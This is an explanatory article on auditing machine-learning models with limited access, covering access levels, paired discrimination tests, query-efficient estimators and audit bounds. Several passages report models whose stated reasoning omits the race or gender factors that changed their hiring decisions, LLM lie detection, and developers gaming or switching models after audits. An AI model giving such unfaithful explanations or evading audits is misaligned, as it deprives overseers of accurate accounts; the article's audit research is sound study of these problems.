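# Auditing machine-learning models without seeing inside them: what queries, training inputs and actual outcomes reveal

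## Three levels of access an auditor can have

An algorithm audit systematically evaluates a computer system against set criteria, which may come from a law, an industry standard or the developer's own claims about its product. Many audited systems are machine-learning models, programs whose behaviour comes from patterns in past data instead of rules written by a programmer. Lenders use these models to score loan applicants, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The large language models behind chatbots are also machine-learning models. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists the European Union's AI Act and New York City's Local Law 144, which covers hiring software, among the laws that require audits or similar assessments.

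Researchers use the word "audit" in two senses. Some mean a formal check of compliance, as in accountancy, and others mean a targeted test of one behaviour, such as bias against a group. The second sense goes back to the original audit studies, which government economists developed to detect racial discrimination in housing. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) recounts this history and defines an audit broadly enough to cover both senses, as an empirical study that compares how a system performs with how it ought to perform, as part of holding somebody to account.

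Auditors may be the developer's own staff, contractors it pays, or outsiders with no contract, such as regulators, journalists and academics. Their access tends to depend on which of these they are. Internal teams may have full access to the model and its training, while external researchers can often only interact with the finished product, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026). Companies have reasons to limit access, including trade secrets, the privacy of the people in their data, and security.

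### One loan application

Suppose a bank uses a model, f, to score loan applications. The input x is a list of facts about one applicant: an income of €32,000, four years in the same job, €6,000 of other debt, and one missed payment. Within a second, the model returns a prediction f(x), say 0.81, which estimates the chance that this person will repay. The bank lends to anyone who scores 0.75 or more. If it lends, it learns the outcome, y, two years later, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. If it doesn't lend, there is no outcome. A query is one input that somebody sends to the model, together with the prediction that comes back.

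An auditor might have any or none of these. In *Algorithm Auditing*, Koshiyama, Kazim and Treleaven (2022) thought the usual choice between "white box" and "black box" was too crude and proposed seven levels of access. In a longer version, *Towards algorithm auditing*, Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues (2024) kept the seven levels and used symbols to specify what the auditor has at each.

At level 1, process access, the auditor cannot run the model and works from checklists and information about the development process. Level 2 lets the auditor query the model, level 3 adds the training inputs, and level 4 adds the outcomes. Level 5 gives control of the parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts, so the auditor can recalibrate the model without knowing its type. Level 6 adds the objective L, the measure of success that the developer trained the model on, which lets the auditor retrain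 the model. Level 7, the white box, adds the model's type and architecture, so the auditor knows what the developer knows. An auditor who can run the model but never sees inside it works at levels 2 to 4.

### Queries, inputs, outcomes

At level 2, called black-box access, the auditor can call f on any artificial input x\*. The company may also supply the names, types and ranges of the variables, but the auditor learns nothing about how real applicants are distributed. In the bank's case, the auditor can invent an applicant, submit the application twice with only the sex changed, and see the score drop from 0.81 to 0.72. That would show that changing the sex is enough for this applicant to lose the loan, but not how many real people lose a loan this way.

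The auditor still lacks the distribution of x. Suppose the model approves everyone who earns over €30,000 and nobody else. An auditor who makes up incomes spread evenly between €10,000 and €50,000, for both men and women, will find that half of each group gets a loan and report no gap. But if 70 per cent of the men who really apply earn over €30,000 and only 55 per cent of the women do, the true selection rates (the share of each group that gets the favourable prediction) are 70 and 55 per cent. *P2NIA* (2025) argues more generally that an auditor who lacks the platform's data distribution gets a biased estimate of the model.

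Input access, level 3, fills that gap by letting the auditor run the model on the inputs the developer used to train and validate it. The auditor still does not learn what happened to the people concerned. Suppose the bank's file holds 1,000 past borrowers, 600 men and 400 women. If the model scores 420 of the men and 220 of the women above the cut-off, the auditor can calculate the rates of 70 and 55 per cent instead of guessing them.

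Outcome access, level 4, adds the actual outcome, y, for the same records. If 480 of the men repaid and the model would have approved 384 of them, its true positive rate for men is 80 per cent. If 250 women repaid and the model would have approved 200 of them, the rate for women is also 80 per cent, so men and women who repay are equally likely to be approved. If instead 300 women repaid and the model would have approved only 195 of them, the rate for women is 65 per cent. The model approves 220 women in total in both cases, so an auditor without y cannot tell which case is true.

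Koshiyama and colleagues list typical analyses for each level under four headings. The table gives those for levels 2 to 4, in slightly plainer words.

| | Black-box access (level 2) | Input access (level 3) | Outcome access (level 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor holds | f(·) and invented inputs x\* | f(·) and the training and validation inputs x | f(·), x and the outcomes y |
| Explainability | Feature relevance; partial dependence (how predictions move as one input varies) | Surrogate explanations (a simpler model fitted to the predictions of f) | Accuracy of explanations |
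| Robustness | Adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make the model fail) | Synthetic data close to the real inputs, to see how brittle the model is | Concept drift analysis (whether outcomes still depend on inputs as they did) |
| Fairness | Adversarial tests for bias | Gaps in selection rates | Gaps in true and false positive rates |
| Privacy | Statistical disclosure (confidential facts that leak through predictions) | Membership inference (was this record in the training data?) and property inference (what was the training data like as a whole?) | Inversion attacks (working back from the model to the data) |

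Their name for the fairness test at level 3, "bias in outcome", is misleading because the test compares predictions, and an auditor at that level does not have the actual outcomes, y.

Some of the placements are debatable. An outsider can attempt membership inference with queries alone, but an auditor who also has the training inputs can count how often the guesses are right. An auditor who has only the training records will usually need newer outcomes to detect concept drift, because it is a change over time and those records all date from before the model went into use.

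### Detail and concealment

Koshiyama and colleagues claim that detail, meaning the accuracy and richness of what the auditor can report, rises with the level of access, while concealment, the amount of information the company keeps to itself, falls. They call these the monotonic properties of the order. They rate detail from "low" at level 1 to "very high" at level 7, and concealment from "very high" to "low".

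These ratings are the judgement of people who work in auditing (Koshiyama and Kazim co-founded an auditing company, Holistic AI), and the papers report no experiment to support them. Black-box access and input access both get "medium" for detail and "high" for concealment, although a bank that hands over its borrowers' files has surely disclosed more than one that only answers queries.

More access reduces concealment almost by definition, but whether it also yields more detail is an empirical question, and the evidence is more mixed. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks as auditors and varied their size, the number of queries they got, and how far into a model they could see. When the task was to estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions across 1,650 small classifiers, the number of queries and the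 auditor's size mattered more than access to the model's interior. Interior access was decisive when the auditor had to catch a developer who answered a query with the model's response to a different input. In a third task, detecting lies by large language models, more access did not always help with kinds of lie missing from the auditor's training data. In principle, extra access should never hurt, because an auditor can ignore what it does not need, but someone still has to fit a method to the extra information. The experiments varied access from the model's output inward, so they bear more on the upper levels of the scheme than on the steps from 2 to 4.

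Black-box access varies in how much of the model's output the auditor sees. The bank's interface might return only the decision ("approve" or "refuse"), the score (0.81), or the logit, which is the raw number the model converts into a score. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) compares the three. For one model, the audit needed an average of 191 samples with decisions alone, 94 with scores and 77 with logits.

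The quality of the data can matter more than the level of access. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of a model that predicts reoffending, using records of people released on parole in Georgia. The true gap between Black and white people in the rate of positive predictions was 7 percentage points. Auditors with individual records for 1,000 people got the direction of the gap wrong in over 10 per cent of samples, and those with records for 500 people got it wrong in 25 per cent. Group totals from more than 5,000 people were generally reliable, even with random noise added to protect privacy. An auditor given only totals sees less than one given a few hundred complete records, but may well get a more accurate answer.

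### Do the levels nest?

In principle, levels 2 to 4 are nested, with each higher level adding one kind of access to the level below. Level 1 does not fit this pattern because a query interface does not come with interviews or design documents. Several ordinary kinds of audit do not fit this pattern either.

An auditor with its own labelled data can have part of level 4 without having level 3. For example, the bank may offer only a query interface, which is level 2, while a consumer group has collected loan histories from 2,000 volunteers and knows who repaid. The group can submit the volunteers' details and compare predictions with outcomes, an analysis from the level 4 column, much as the *Gender Shades* study did with labelled photographs of faces. But it doesn't know whether the volunteers resemble the bank's applicants, and it can't check a guess about membership because it lacks the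 training records that define level 3.

Other auditors have data on outcomes but cannot query the model. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined the tax administration's fraud-detection algorithm for childcare allowances. According to Zaccour and colleagues, it had only confusion matrices for each gender, which are tables that count the right and wrong predictions of each kind. It could not run the algorithm and had none of the input data, but its analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings. ProPublica's journalists were in a similar position when they analysed the COMPAS reoffending scores, though they had individual records. Auditors like these can compare error rates between groups, a level 4 analysis, but they cannot run the simplest level 2 test, which is to change one fact about a person and see how the output changes.

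In an even more unusual French case, the non-profit La Quadrature du Net knew the objective function of the family allowance fund's fraud model, a level 6 item, but had neither query access nor labelled data. It built a replica of the model and tested it on made-up typical households.

The last awkward case is an audit that uses records from the model's use instead of the training and validation data that levels 3 and 4 cover. Auditors often get such records. Cen and Alur describe how this works under Local Law 144. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios (a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate) on historical data from employers' use of the tool, and may use test data only if there is too little historical data. Koshiyama and colleagues class the law as requiring level 4, but neither figure needs an outcome, such as how well a candidate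 did in the job. Both need only predictions and group membership, so this is a level 3 analysis on inputs that are not level 3 inputs. The source of the inputs also affects what the audit can show. If the pool of applicants has changed since training, the auditor needs records from use to see how the tool treats the people who now apply, but still needs the older data to see what it leaks about the people it learned from.

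Cen and Alur reach a similar view by comparing access to the training data, the training procedure, the untrained architecture and the trained model. They conclude that no form of access is "uniformly better" than the others. This is partly because the same training data can produce many different models, so an auditor who has studied the data may still not know how the finished model behaves. They find a strict order only among forms of access to the trained model, since an auditor can compute probabilities from the parameters and predictions from the probabilities. Levels 2 to 4 are probably best treated as three ingredients (queries, inputs and outcomes) that a cooperative developer hands over in that order. When the ingredients come from elsewhere, the auditor has to ask which ones it has and whose records they are.

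### Black, grey and white boxes

The names for these levels vary between papers. Koshiyama and colleagues call level 2 "black box" and level 4 "grey box", but note that some authors call level 4 a black box as well. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, follow the usage of software testing and computer security, where "grey" means a partial view of the inside. Their examples of grey-box access include the activations of some neurons and the probabilities from which a language model samples its words. They class training data as "outside-the-box" access, along with source code, documentation and the developer's internal test results.

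| What the auditor holds | Koshiyama and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Black box (level 2) | Black box |
| Queries and training inputs | Input access (level 3) | Black box plus some outside-the-box |
| Queries, training inputs and outcomes | Grey box (level 4) | Black box plus some outside-the-box |
| Queries and some activations or probabilities | No separate level | Grey box |
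| All the internals, without the training data | No separate level | White box |
| Documents about development, no queries | Process access (level 1) | Outside-the-box |

Writers on large language models mostly follow Casper and colleagues' terminology. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses "grey-box" for limited access to a model's internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines black-box access as querying a model without any view of its internals, and says most current third-party evaluations work this way.

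People who audit decision-making systems use the term "black-box" more loosely. Zaccour and colleagues apply it even when the auditor has the true outcomes. Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms commercially, uses it in mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024) for work on all the historical data she can get from a company, and says she does not rely on synthetic inputs. *Familiar methods can help to ensure trustworthy AI*, a blog post on the seven levels, uses "black-box" for the lowest level, where the auditor can observe the system only indirectly. O'Neil wrote her post to rebut Casper and colleagues. They disagree about whether black-box access is enough, partly because she uses the term for audits with real people's records, while the auditor they describe has to invent the inputs.

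## Testing for discrimination with invented inputs

An auditor who can only query a model can still run a controlled experiment. The auditor submits an input x, then a copy x′ that differs only in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race on which the law restricts unequal treatment. If the model's outputs f(x) and f(x′) differ, x and x′ are a discriminatory pair. When the model returns a score, the auditor picks a threshold γ and counts the pair only if |f(x) − f(x′)| > γ. Changing only the sex of the bank's applicant lowers the score from 0.81 to 0.72, so the two inputs are a discriminatory pair for any γ below 0.09.

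This paired test comes from experiments on employers. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with about 5,000 fictitious CVs, randomly giving each a name common among white or Black Americans. The CVs with white-sounding names got about 50 per cent more callbacks. An employer who received the same CV under two names would have become suspicious, so the economists could only compare averages across many CVs. An auditor can compare a model's two answers directly if the model keeps no memory of earlier queries. The auditor also doesn't need to know the right prediction, because the test only checks whether the two predictions agree.

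### Sampling and searching

The hard part is choosing which input x to test, because there are too many to try them all. The datasets used in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) allow between 9.2 million and 4.13 quadrillion distinct inputs.

*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) uses the simplest method, random sampling. Its tool, Themis, invents an applicant by drawing each characteristic uniformly from its permitted values. It then tries the other values of the protected attribute until one changes the prediction or all have been tried. The causal discrimination score is the share p of invented applicants whose prediction changes. After r applicants, the margin of error is z√(p(1−p)/r), where z depends on the auditor's chosen confidence level. Themis stops sampling once that margin is small enough.

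They compared this with a group score, the difference between the groups' rates of favourable predictions. One of their test models was a decision tree that predicted income from census data and was trained with a method meant to prevent discrimination by sex. Its group score for sex was only 0.52 per cent, but its causal score was 11.27 per cent. The scores can differ this much if the model favours men in some pairs and women in others. If a is the share of pairs in which only the man gets the favourable prediction, and b the share in which only the woman does, the causal score is a + b, while the group score is |a − b| because opposite cases cancel out. Here the two shares would be about 5.9 and 5.4 per cent.

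The group score therefore can never exceed the causal score when the invented inputs combine characteristics freely, as Galhotra and colleagues prove in general. Yet for one logistic regression they estimated a group score of 8.90 per cent and a causal score of 7.20 per cent, so sampling error must account for at least 1.7 points. The causal score also depends on how many alternatives there are to try. One model scored 98.1 per cent for country and race together, which means that for nearly every invented person, at least one other combination of country and race changed the prediction. It does not mean that a typical change of country and race would do so.

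Random sampling wastes queries if the discriminatory pairs are concentrated in a small part of the input space. Adversarial bias testing searches for them deliberately. *Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) introduced Aequitas, a tool that starts with a global search, drawing inputs uniformly and testing each one until it finds some discriminatory ones. (If 1 per cent of inputs are discriminatory, 300 draws will include at least one about 95 per cent of the time.) A local search then starts from each discriminatory input, changes one unprotected attribute by a small step, and tests again.

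The bank's applicant earns €32,000 and has €6,000 of debt. At an income of €33,000, the scores might be 0.82 for a man and 0.73 for a woman, and at €7,000 of debt they might be 0.80 and 0.71, which gives two more hits. The method works because small changes to an input rarely move a model's prediction much, so the neighbours of a discriminatory pair are usually discriminatory too. The basic version of Aequitas chooses at random which fact to change and in which direction. A more elaborate version learns which direction has been producing hits, and the most elaborate also learns which facts are worth changing. Up to 70 per cent of the inputs Aequitas generated were discriminatory.

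Later tools mostly change how one of the two searches picks its next input. *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models* (2018) uses symbolic execution, which works out what input would send a program down a chosen path. Its tool beat Themis in all but one comparison. The tool in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021) follows the model's gradients, which measure how fast the prediction changes as each input value changes and aren't available to a black-box auditor. According to *Dissecting Global Search*, improving the global search helps more than improving the local one, and existing tools still perform poorly on models that are already relatively fair.

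Du and Chen's method, CausalFT, finds the unprotected characteristic most closely tied to the protected one and lets the two inputs in a test pair differ in both. Adding it to existing search tools improved them in 1,209 of 1,296 test cases. Some of that gain may come from this looser definition of discrimination. If a pair differs in both age and marital status, the auditor can't tell which difference changed the model's output.

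### Why a count of pairs is not a rate

The 70 per cent that Udeshi and colleagues report is the success rate of a search, not the share of people whom the model treats unfairly.

Suppose the bank's model takes 0.09 off every woman's score. Changing the sex then changes the decision only for applicants who would score at least 0.75 but less than 0.84 as a man. A search that finds this band can stay inside it and return 7,000 pairs from 10,000 attempts. Sex decides the loan for every real applicant in the band, but the search returns the same 7,000 pairs whether they make up 2 per cent of applicants or 30 per cent. Many of the pairs will also be near copies of each other, since an applicant with €32,000 and one with €32,100 count separately.

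Uniform sampling avoids this problem, but it is as likely to draw a 19-year-old with an income of €200,000 as a 40-year-old with €32,000. Udeshi and colleagues also estimate the share of discriminatory inputs this way, repeatedly drawing 1,000 at random and averaging the results. The average stabilises after about 400 rounds, but it is a share of all possible inputs, including unrealistic ones. Galhotra and colleagues use a separate term, "apparent discrimination", for scores on a realistic subset of inputs. To compute those, the auditor needs to know what real applicants look like. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) also criticises pair-finding methods because they typically show that discriminatory inputs exist without testing whether the gap between groups is statistically significant.

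If a search finds no discriminatory inputs, Udeshi and colleagues argue that the model is fair with high probability. That seems right if "fair" means that discriminatory inputs are rare among all possible inputs. But a tiny fraction of four quadrillion is still a lot of inputs, and real applicants may be concentrated among them. *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (2022) notes that testing can find counter-examples to fairness but cannot prove it.

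One pair is still enough to refute a bank's claim that its model never takes sex into account, however unusual the applicant. Developers can also use the pairs as training data. Udeshi and colleagues retrained models on the inputs Aequitas found and cut the share of discriminatory inputs by up to 94 per cent.

### Estimating a gap on a query budget

An auditor needs a pool of realistic inputs to find out how large a gap is, not just whether pairs exist. The auditor may collect these inputs itself, but queries can cost money or be limited in number. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, designed the Bounded Active Fairness Auditor (BAFA) to estimate the gap accurately with few queries.

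BAFA usually estimates the difference in AUC between two groups. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. In an audit of a hate-speech detector, the positive cases are hateful comments, the negative cases are harmless ones, and the groups are the people the comments are about. The auditor needs more than strict black-box access, because they must already have the comments, the group each one is about, and its correct label.

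BAFA first queries the audited model with a small sample of texts spread across the groups. It then trains two small language models to imitate the audited one. Both must come within a set tolerance of every score seen so far, but one is trained to make the gap between groups as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible. The two gaps are the ends of an interval. Until half the interval's width falls below the target error, BAFA queries the texts on which the two imitators disagree most and trains them again. It then returns the midpoint as its estimate of the gap.

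Hartmann and colleagues tried this on two systems, with a pool of about 50,000 texts each. One was a hate-speech classifier that they had deliberately biased by flipping training labels, giving it an AUC gap of about 0.14. The other was OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4.1-mini, which had to infer people's occupations from short biographies. Its gap between men and women was about 0.02 to 0.045. The table gives the average number of queries before the mean error fell below the target, over 20 runs. Stratified sampling draws texts at random from each subgroup.

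| Audited system | Target error | BAFA | BAFA's bounds, with stratified queries | Stratified sampling alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hate-speech classifier | 0.02 | 144 | 457 | 5,956 |
| Biased hate-speech classifier | 0.05 | 80 | 137 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini on biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 512 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini on biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 210 | 212 |

The main saving is 41-fold, from 5,956 queries to 144. Most of it comes from the imitators' bounds, and the choice of queries adds roughly another factor of three. The exact multiple is uncertain, because the confidence interval for stratified sampling runs from 1,268 to 7,652 queries. On GPT-4.1-mini, the saving is about fivefold at the strict target and small at the loose one. The loose target is not very informative for that model, because the true gap is below 0.05 and an auditor who guessed zero without making any queries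 would already be within 0.05 of the truth.

BAFA's intervals contained the true gap more than 95 per cent of the time on the hate-speech classifier, but less often on GPT-4.1-mini, which is much larger than the imitators and built differently. When the models differ in this way, Hartmann and colleagues advise treating the interval as a working proxy, without a guarantee. BAFA also did worse than plain sampling in the first 100 to 120 queries on GPT-4.1-mini. Any saving in queries requires a lot of computing time, because BAFA retrains the imitators after every batch.

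Regulators often need a verdict more than an estimate. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* starts from a tolerance, say a gap of 5 percentage points in selection rates. After every query, the auditor calculates how likely the data are under the best-fitting explanation with a gap above 5 points and under the best-fitting one with a gap of 5 points or less. The test statistic Λ is the logarithm of the ratio of the first likelihood to the second. The auditor finds a violation if Λ reaches 2.77, which means the data are 16 times likelier under the violating explanation. It clears the model if Λ falls to −1.56, which means they are almost five times likelier under the compliant one. Otherwise it makes another query, up to a limit of 4,000.

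Suppose that after 400 queries the bank's model has approved 140 of 200 men and 110 of 200 women. The observed gap is 15 points, three times the tolerance, but Λ is only about 2.2, so the auditor keeps querying. If the approval rates hold steady, Λ passes 2.77 at about 515 queries in total.

The number of queries needed depends heavily on how far the true gap is from the tolerance. The decision-only audit that needed 191 queries was of a model with a 17-point gap. For a model with a 9-point gap on a different dataset, *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* reports an average of 2,349 queries, and a quarter of the runs reached no verdict. Gaps in true positive rates were even harder to test, and 80 per cent of the audits of one model with a 7.5-point gap ended without a verdict. None of the decision-only audits cleared a model that was over the tolerance, so the procedure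 tends to end without a verdict rather than wrongly pass a model. An auditor that reaches no verdict should probably say so explicitly, because a company could easily present that result as a pass.

### Audits of face analysis and hiring

The best-known audit of commercial AI, *Gender Shades* (2018), used individual photographs instead of pairs. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and labelled each by gender and skin type. They submitted the photographs to gender classifiers sold by Microsoft, IBM and Face++ and checked the results against their labels, without which they could not have measured errors. The classifiers got the gender wrong for up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, but for at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

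In the follow-up, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the three companies' updated products and found that errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not covered, misclassified 31 and 23 per cent of darker-skinned women respectively. This suggests that publicly naming the original three companies had some effect on them, though a comparison of five companies can't rule out other causes.

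Like *Gender Shades*, BAFA's test of GPT-4.1-mini compares different people, in this case using biographies of men and women. Most audits of language models in hiring instead use Bertrand and Mullainathan's method of changing the name on a CV. Early audits of this kind found little racial or gender bias once the prompt told the models not to discriminate.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, suspected that the prompts were too simple. They reused information technology CVs from an earlier study, gave each candidate a name that signalled a Black or white man or woman, and had models decide whether to interview them. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias. With the original short prompts, the four open-weight models they tested showed racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points. The researchers then added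 details a real recruiter might include: the company's name, the job's location, and a description of the company culture from its careers page. With text from Meta's page, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 percentage points to 11.

GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were leading commercial models at the time, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same setting. Asking them to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back with an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. (For that last test the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.)

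Every gap favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks deleted Meta's language about diversity to test whether it was responsible, but the gap stayed about the same. They also read the models' reasoning, including Claude 4 Sonnet's explanations for 63 CVs on which its decision changed with the candidate's race or gender. None of these explanations mentioned race or gender, so an auditor who read only them would have missed the effect that the pairs revealed.

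These figures are no guide to current models, and the test still didn't closely match real recruitment, since most prompts had no detailed job description. Another 2025 study, by An and colleagues, did include job descriptions and found gaps of only 1 to 2 points, according to Karvonen and Marks. So more realistic prompts don't consistently raise or lower the measured bias. The result of a paired test depends on both the model and the prompt, so an auditor who doesn't know the employer's prompt may be testing a system that nobody uses.

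### From a pair to discrimination

An auditor who infers discrimination from a difference between two predictions is making several assumptions. The easiest to check is that the protected attribute caused the difference. A credit model normally gives the same score to the same input every time, so any difference must come from the change to the input. A language model can answer the same prompt in different ways, so the auditor has to run each version of the prompt several times and check whether answers differ more often between versions than between repeats of the same version.

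Changing one attribute and nothing else can produce an inconsistent record. In a widely used set of US census records, one field has the values "husband" and "wife", so changing only a married man's sex produces a female husband. Dahal, Kacker and colleagues (2026), in *TabChange*, measured such links by mutual information, which is zero if one attribute reveals nothing about another. In the census data, the mutual information between sex and the husband-or-wife field is 0.27. In the COMPAS data on reoffending, no other field has mutual information above 0.02 with race or 0.01 with sex.

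Dahal and colleagues' method flips only the attribute when its strongest link to another field is 0.1 or less. Above that, a neural network compresses the record, removes the traces of the old value, and rebuilds the record around the new one, adjusting related fields. To check the results, Dahal and colleagues looked for regularities in the data and counted how many altered records respected them. In the COMPAS data, more than 99 per cent of flipped records did. In the German credit data, links to sex and age were also weak, at 0.04, so the method again flipped only the attribute, but just 45 per cent of the records with a changed sex and 43 per cent of those with a changed age respected the regularities. Measuring links between two fields at a time may miss constraints that involve three or four. The 1,000 records may also be too few to separate real constraints from coincidences.

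Adjusting the related fields creates a different problem. If the rebuilt applicant also works shorter hours and earns less, the model may have reacted to the hours or the income. *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 100 papers, distinguishes two definitions that fit the two kinds of pair. Causal fairness requires the prediction to stay the same when only the protected attribute changes. Counterfactual fairness requires it to stay the same when everything that the attribute influences changes too. Causal fairness is easy to test but ignores links between attributes. An auditor who wants to know whether the model uses the field marked "sex" should change only that field, even if the result is a female husband. Testing how a man would have fared as a woman requires a causal theory of how his life would have differed, which people may dispute.

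Names raise the same difficulty. A name that suggests race may also suggest social class or age, so the employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study may have reacted to something other than race. Researchers can address this by using many names and checking whether the gap persists across them. The employers' reason also may not matter much. Whatever it was, they treated equally good CVs differently because of a name, and applicants with names common among Black Americans lost out.

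Search tools can also invent people who could not plausibly exist. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Imitator*, give the example of a pair in which the model grants a loan to a 10-year-old. The model's response to such an input reveals little about how it treats real customers. Their tool learns what realistic records look like and searches among those near the model's decision boundary. They report that, on average, it found over nine times as many discriminatory inputs as earlier tools, and that these inputs were more natural. But the tool needs a sample of real records to learn from, so an auditor who can only query the model would have to find similar data elsewhere.

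Galhotra and colleagues argue that restricting tests to real-world inputs can hide discrimination that a wider search reveals. They have a point, since a bank's customers change, and an applicant who is unlikely today may turn up next year. It seems reasonable to keep the unrealistic pairs as evidence about how the model works, but to leave them out of any claim about how many people it harms.

Even a realistic pair of inputs shows objectionable discrimination only if the attribute ought to be irrelevant. A model's estimate of ovarian cancer risk, for example, should depend on sex. Galhotra and colleagues say that discrimination as they define it isn't necessarily bad.

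The method's most serious gap is that it cannot detect discrimination on a protected attribute that the model does not take as an input. If the bank deletes sex from its forms, paired tests on sex will show no difference, and the causal score will be exactly zero. The model may still treat men and women differently through a proxy, an unprotected fact that correlates with the protected one. Udeshi and colleagues give the example of ethnic groups that live in particular parts of a city, so that an address reveals ethnicity. Galhotra and colleagues describe a similar case from 2016, when Amazon used software to decide which areas would get free same-day delivery. The software did not use race explicitly, but it excluded minority neighbourhoods, often when it included every surrounding neighbourhood.

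An auditor can respond by varying the proxy instead. Karvonen and Marks took names off the CVs and added membership of a college's alumni network. They assigned some candidates to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others to Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white and in the same two cities. The models favoured the candidates from Howard and Morehouse. But a college also suggests prestige and subject strengths, so the comparison alone doesn't show that race was the reason. The researchers' best evidence required access to the internals of the open-weight models, which a black-box auditor doesn't have. When they neutralised the internal signals that tracked race in a separate set of examples, the preference largely disappeared.

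An auditor using invented inputs can test only the proxies they think of, and must argue separately about what each proxy conveys besides the protected trait. Suppose a bank's auditor changes an applicant's postcode and the score drops by 0.05. Whether that hurts women more than men depends on who lives in each postcode and applies to the bank, which the auditor can't learn from invented applicants.

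## Rare behaviour and altered answers that queries can miss

Even an auditor with a realistic pool of applicants sees only a sample of what a model does. If the auditor queries n people from each of two groups whose selection rates are p₁ and p₂, the 95 per cent margin of error on the gap is 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n). When both rates are near one half, a margin of 5 percentage points takes about 770 queries per group. A margin of 1 point takes about 19,200, because a margin five times smaller needs 25 times as many queries. Rates near zero need fewer queries for the same margin because their estimates vary less. When both rates are 5 per cent, about 150 queries per group give a 5-point margin, but that margin is as large as the rates themselves, so it is not much use.

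Rare failures are even harder to detect. Suppose a chatbot answers 3,000 randomly chosen prompts without failing. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.1 per cent. The auditor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the chatbot fails less than about once in 1,000 prompts. If a failure happens once in 10,000 prompts, this test has about a 74 per cent chance of missing it, and the auditor would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. At that rate, a service that answers a million prompts a day would fail about 100 times a day.

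Both calculations assume random queries that resemble real use, so they don't apply to a directed search such as Aequitas.

### What an auditor gains by choosing its queries

In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) asked whether a regulator could need fewer queries than random sampling by choosing each query based on earlier answers. The regulator wants to estimate the gap in selection rates to within ε. The model answers yes or no. The regulator knows what the population looks like and which family of models the company uses, such as linear classifiers, but not which member. Random sampling needs on the order of 1/ε² queries whatever the family.

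Knowing the model's family can greatly reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and approves anyone whose total is above a cut-off. The auditor can vary one input at a time and find the value at which the answer flips by halving the range with each query. It can then calculate the selection rates from these flip points without further queries. Yan and Zhang prove that if both groups follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions and the model has d inputs, the number of queries needed is of the order of d or 1/ε², whichever is smaller, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 20 inputs and an error of 1 point, their method would need several hundred queries per group, compared with about 19,200 for random sampling.

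This advantage can disappear with more flexible models. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which a family of models can give every possible pattern of answers. Yan and Zhang's lower bound applies to families with a VC dimension of at least 1,600 and to errors (ε) of at most 2.5 points. If the VC dimension is larger than 1/ε², any strategy that makes substantially fewer than 1/ε² queries will miss the true gap by more than ε at least one time in eight for some population and some model in the family. The theorem only guarantees that such hard cases exist, so it doesn't contradict BAFA's 41-fold saving on one hate-speech classifier. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves a minimum number of queries for comparisons among several groups, again assuming that the company behaves honestly.

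### Models that change after the audit

A company might also pass an audit and then change its model. Yan and Zhang cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal as a precedent for gaming a test. They assume the company can switch to any other model in the same family that gives the same answers to every query the auditor has already made. If any of those answers changed, the auditor could expose the switch by repeating the query. They call an audit manipulation-proof if every model the company could switch to has a gap within ε of the auditor's estimate.

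This guarantee takes many more queries. Suppose the men's selection rate is fixed and known, 1,000 different women might apply, and the company's family of models includes every possible pattern of decisions about them. An auditor can estimate the women's rate to within 25 points with about 15 random queries, and would need the same number for a million women. But even after the auditor has queried 400 of the women, the company can still change its decisions on the other 600, so the rate could lie anywhere in a range 60 points wide. To guarantee an error of at most 25 points either way, the auditor has to query at least half of the women.

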